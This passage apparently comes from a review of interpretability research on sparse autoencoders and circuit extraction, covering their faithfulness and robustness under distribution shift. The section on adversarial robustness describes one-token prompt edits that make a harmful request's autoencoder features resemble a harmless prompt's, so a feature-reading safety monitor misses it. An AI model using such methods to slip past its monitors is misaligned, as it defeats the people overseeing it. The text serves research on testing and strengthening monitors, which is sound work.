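$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

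The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature. Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ close to $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping few features active.

Researchers also want each feature to stand for one concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that this can require more active features or a less accurate reconstruction. Suppose half of all images show both stripes and a mane, a quarter show only stripes and a quarter show only a mane. An autoencoder has two features but can use only one per image. If each feature stands for one concept, the autoencoder misses a concept on half the images, so its average error is 0.5. If one feature means "stripes" and the other means "stripes and mane", it makes an error only on the images with just a mane, so its average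 error is 0.25.

For autoencoders with one concept per feature, and under simplifying assumptions such as concept directions at right angles, Mencattini and colleagues derived a simple rule:

$$\text{average error} + \text{average number of active features} = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

The images in the example contain 1.5 concepts on average. An autoencoder with single-concept features would need at least 1.25 active features per image to reach an error of 0.25.

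The mixed feature is efficient because stripes and manes usually appear together. If the data shift so that they no longer do, for instance because mud covers most zebras' stripes, the autoencoder's description will wrongly include stripes for every zebra that shows only its mane. An efficient description of a network can therefore become misleading when the data change, even if the network still recognizes the zebras.

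*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows a related failure with new combinations of familiar concepts. In a small example with three concepts, training included two of the three possible pairs. Even an autoencoder trained with the correct concept values could not reconstruct the missing pair. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of features separately for each input, recovered all three concepts.

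### When the text or the attacker changes

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain part of the problem geometrically. A language model's activations vary mostly along certain directions, and a new kind of text can change these directions. An autoencoder trained on the old text still describes the activations mainly with the old directions. Lim and colleagues measure the distance between the two sets of directions, and prove upper and lower limits on the avoidable reconstruction error that both grow with the square of this distance.

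The remedy rotates the learned directions towards the new ones and then adjusts them, using about 2,000 activations from the new text. This took half a second for GPT-2 Small. The test used prompts meant to cause hallucinations and a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but predicts a neuron block's output from its input. Replacing the block's real output with the transcoder's version changed the model's prediction error by 0.047 before the adjustment and by 0.001 after it.

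Rotation alone gave worse results on another measure, which is how much the model's output changes when the most important features are removed. That score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 with rotation alone, but rose to 0.96 with both steps. In one prompt where the model predicted "American", adjusting the description reversed the apparent effect of three selected features, from pushing against nationality words to pushing towards them. The same features were active in both cases, so anyone who relies on feature labels would need to recheck them after a shift.

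Autoencoder features can also work well on shifted data. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers did better on shifted images when they used autoencoder features instead of the models' original features, except when the model was a ResNet.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an attacker can manipulate the features used to describe a model without much effect on the model's own activations. In most of their tests on Gemma and Llama models, changing or adding a single token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt was enough. In some tests, they tried to make the active features of a harmful request resemble those of an unrelated harmless prompt. In one case, replacing a token doubled the overlap between two prompts' active features.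 A safety monitor that reads these features could therefore miss a harmful request that the model still processes almost as before.

The attack algorithm used the gradients of the model and the autoencoder, which an outside user of a closed system would not normally have. But developers who publish both the model and the autoencoder would give attackers access to those gradients.

### How a circuit can leave out a backup

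To extract a circuit, researchers usually run a model on many examples of one task, estimate how much each connection affects the answer, and average the estimates. They keep the connections with the highest averages and check how much of the model's behavior the circuit reproduces:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the correct answer beats a wrong one, and "nothing" means every connection has been ablated. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 does as well as the full model.

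Suppose one attention head finds the right name in ordinary sentences, and a backup head supplies it only when the main head fails. On ordinary sentences, the backup's score is zero, so the circuit omits it and still has a faithfulness of 1. On unusual sentences where the main head finds nothing, the full model uses the backup to answer correctly, but the circuit fails. Someone who relied on the circuit would wrongly predict that the full model fails too.

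*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "OR gate" for an arrangement in which either part is enough on its own, and reports that standard methods often detect only some of the parts. Gong and colleagues took the known circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2 Small and added the components that their co-ablation method ranked highest. This roughly halved a measure of the circuit's incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

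A circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 versions of four tasks by changing details such as word order or the number of people in a sentence. They compared the circuits for 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

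In one task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, then asks what is in one box. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues did not test whether the components missing from the circuit were backups. The model may instead use different main components for different positions.

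High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit describes a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about boxes, they got one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit for only one of the tasks failed badly on the other.

### Simplified circuits that follow a different rule

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that simplifying a model can hide how well it generalizes. They trained small transformers to match brackets, then reduced the numbers that control attention in one layer to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The discarded dimensions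 explained little of the variation in the training data but still mattered on new inputs.

When Friedman and colleagues instead made each position attend to only one other position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified version can therefore make a model look either less or more reliable than it is.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found a clearer case in weight-sparse models. The models had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ..." with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first name. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit can get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's.

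The full model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% when both names had the same gender, so it mostly matched the first name. Drori repeated the extraction 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits met the accuracy target on the data used to find them. Many of these 77 had learned to choose the opposite gender to the second name, so they almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

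Drori also extracted circuits for a nonsense task, in which a male name should be followed by "is" and a female name by "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for the ordinary pronoun task had about 10. The search had apparently built a new computation out of the model's parts instead of finding one the model used. Some nodes also had a different meaning inside the circuit than in the full model.

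These results count against the extraction method, not sparse training itself. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori set ablated parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits.

### Keeping only the stable parts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tried to make circuits less dependent on the examples used to find them. They repeated the search on 1,000 random subsets of the data, each containing about 40% of the examples, and kept only components that the search selected more than 95% of the time. With these settings, they guarantee with high confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the decisions about those components.

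In image classifiers, the simplification removed parts that responded to incidental cues, such as the wrist in pictures of digital watches. The new circuits were about half the size of ordinary ones and recognized 95% of ImageNet images of their own class, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. On ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs, they recognized 94%, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model.

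The last comparison counts against the circuit as a description of the full model, because a circuit that succeeds on most images where the model fails does not explain what the model does with them. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. The better evidence for their method is that circuits found on ordinary and shifted images overlapped more when the circuits included only stable components, although the results varied widely for one of the shifted datasets.

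This method may also remove useful backups. A component that matters for only a few unusual examples will not score highly on most random subsets of the data, so the search will rarely select it. The simplified network can therefore be stable under small changes to the dataset but still lack components it needs on a new one.

### A model that became simpler and more robust

Simplicity and robustness can increase together. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens. One copy received ordinary training, while the other also trained against attacks that slightly changed the lists of numbers representing each token. After this training, attacks raised the second copy's prediction error by 0.36 and the ordinary copy's by 1.64. Both still chose the right name in more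 than 99% of test sentences.

Elimadi counted the autoencoder features that were active at the important positions in these sentences. There were 1,196 in the robust model and 1,612 in the ordinary one. The number of connections a circuit needed depended on how much of the model's behavior it had to reproduce:

| Faithfulness required | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
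| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model had no advantage at 85% or below. The ordinary model's main circuit was just as compact, but the last part of its behavior depended on thousands more connections. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so each figure is the smallest tested size that was large enough. The advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks, and again after training on a different collection of text.

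This is good evidence that adversarial training can make it easier to describe a behavior almost completely. The ordinary model's extra connections could still have helped with unusual sentences, and Elimadi did not test the models on shifted text. The robust model also did worse at another task, continuing a date range with a later year. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary model, on a scale where zero means no useful signal. The results come from one small model, with one task on which both copies were equally good.

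### What safety researchers need to test

Some safety claims do not depend on whether simplified networks are fragile. Using an autoencoder or circuit only to describe a model does not change the model's robustness. If a circuit suggests an attack that works on the full model, as happened with the long lists, the weakness is real even if the circuit is incomplete. Similarly, if tests show that an edit stops a harmful behavior on certain prompts, that result holds for those prompts regardless of how researchers found the edit.

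Claims about what a model will do elsewhere need tests on other inputs:

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| A monitor that reads features will catch harmful requests in use | New topics and writing styles, and prompts designed to fool the monitor |
| A model follows the rule that its circuit describes | Prompts on which other plausible rules give different answers |
| Removing a circuit removes the behavior | Ablation on several kinds of prompt, with a search for backups |
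| A sparse model linked by bridges can stand in for a dense one | Comparison of the two models' answers on shifted data |
| A weight-sparse model is as reliable as a dense one | Shifted data, attacks and damage to internal parts, at equal ordinary accuracy |

A claim that a model contains no harmful mechanism is harder to support than any of these, because a search on ordinary prompts will give a component that acts only in rare situations a score near zero, the same as one that does nothing.
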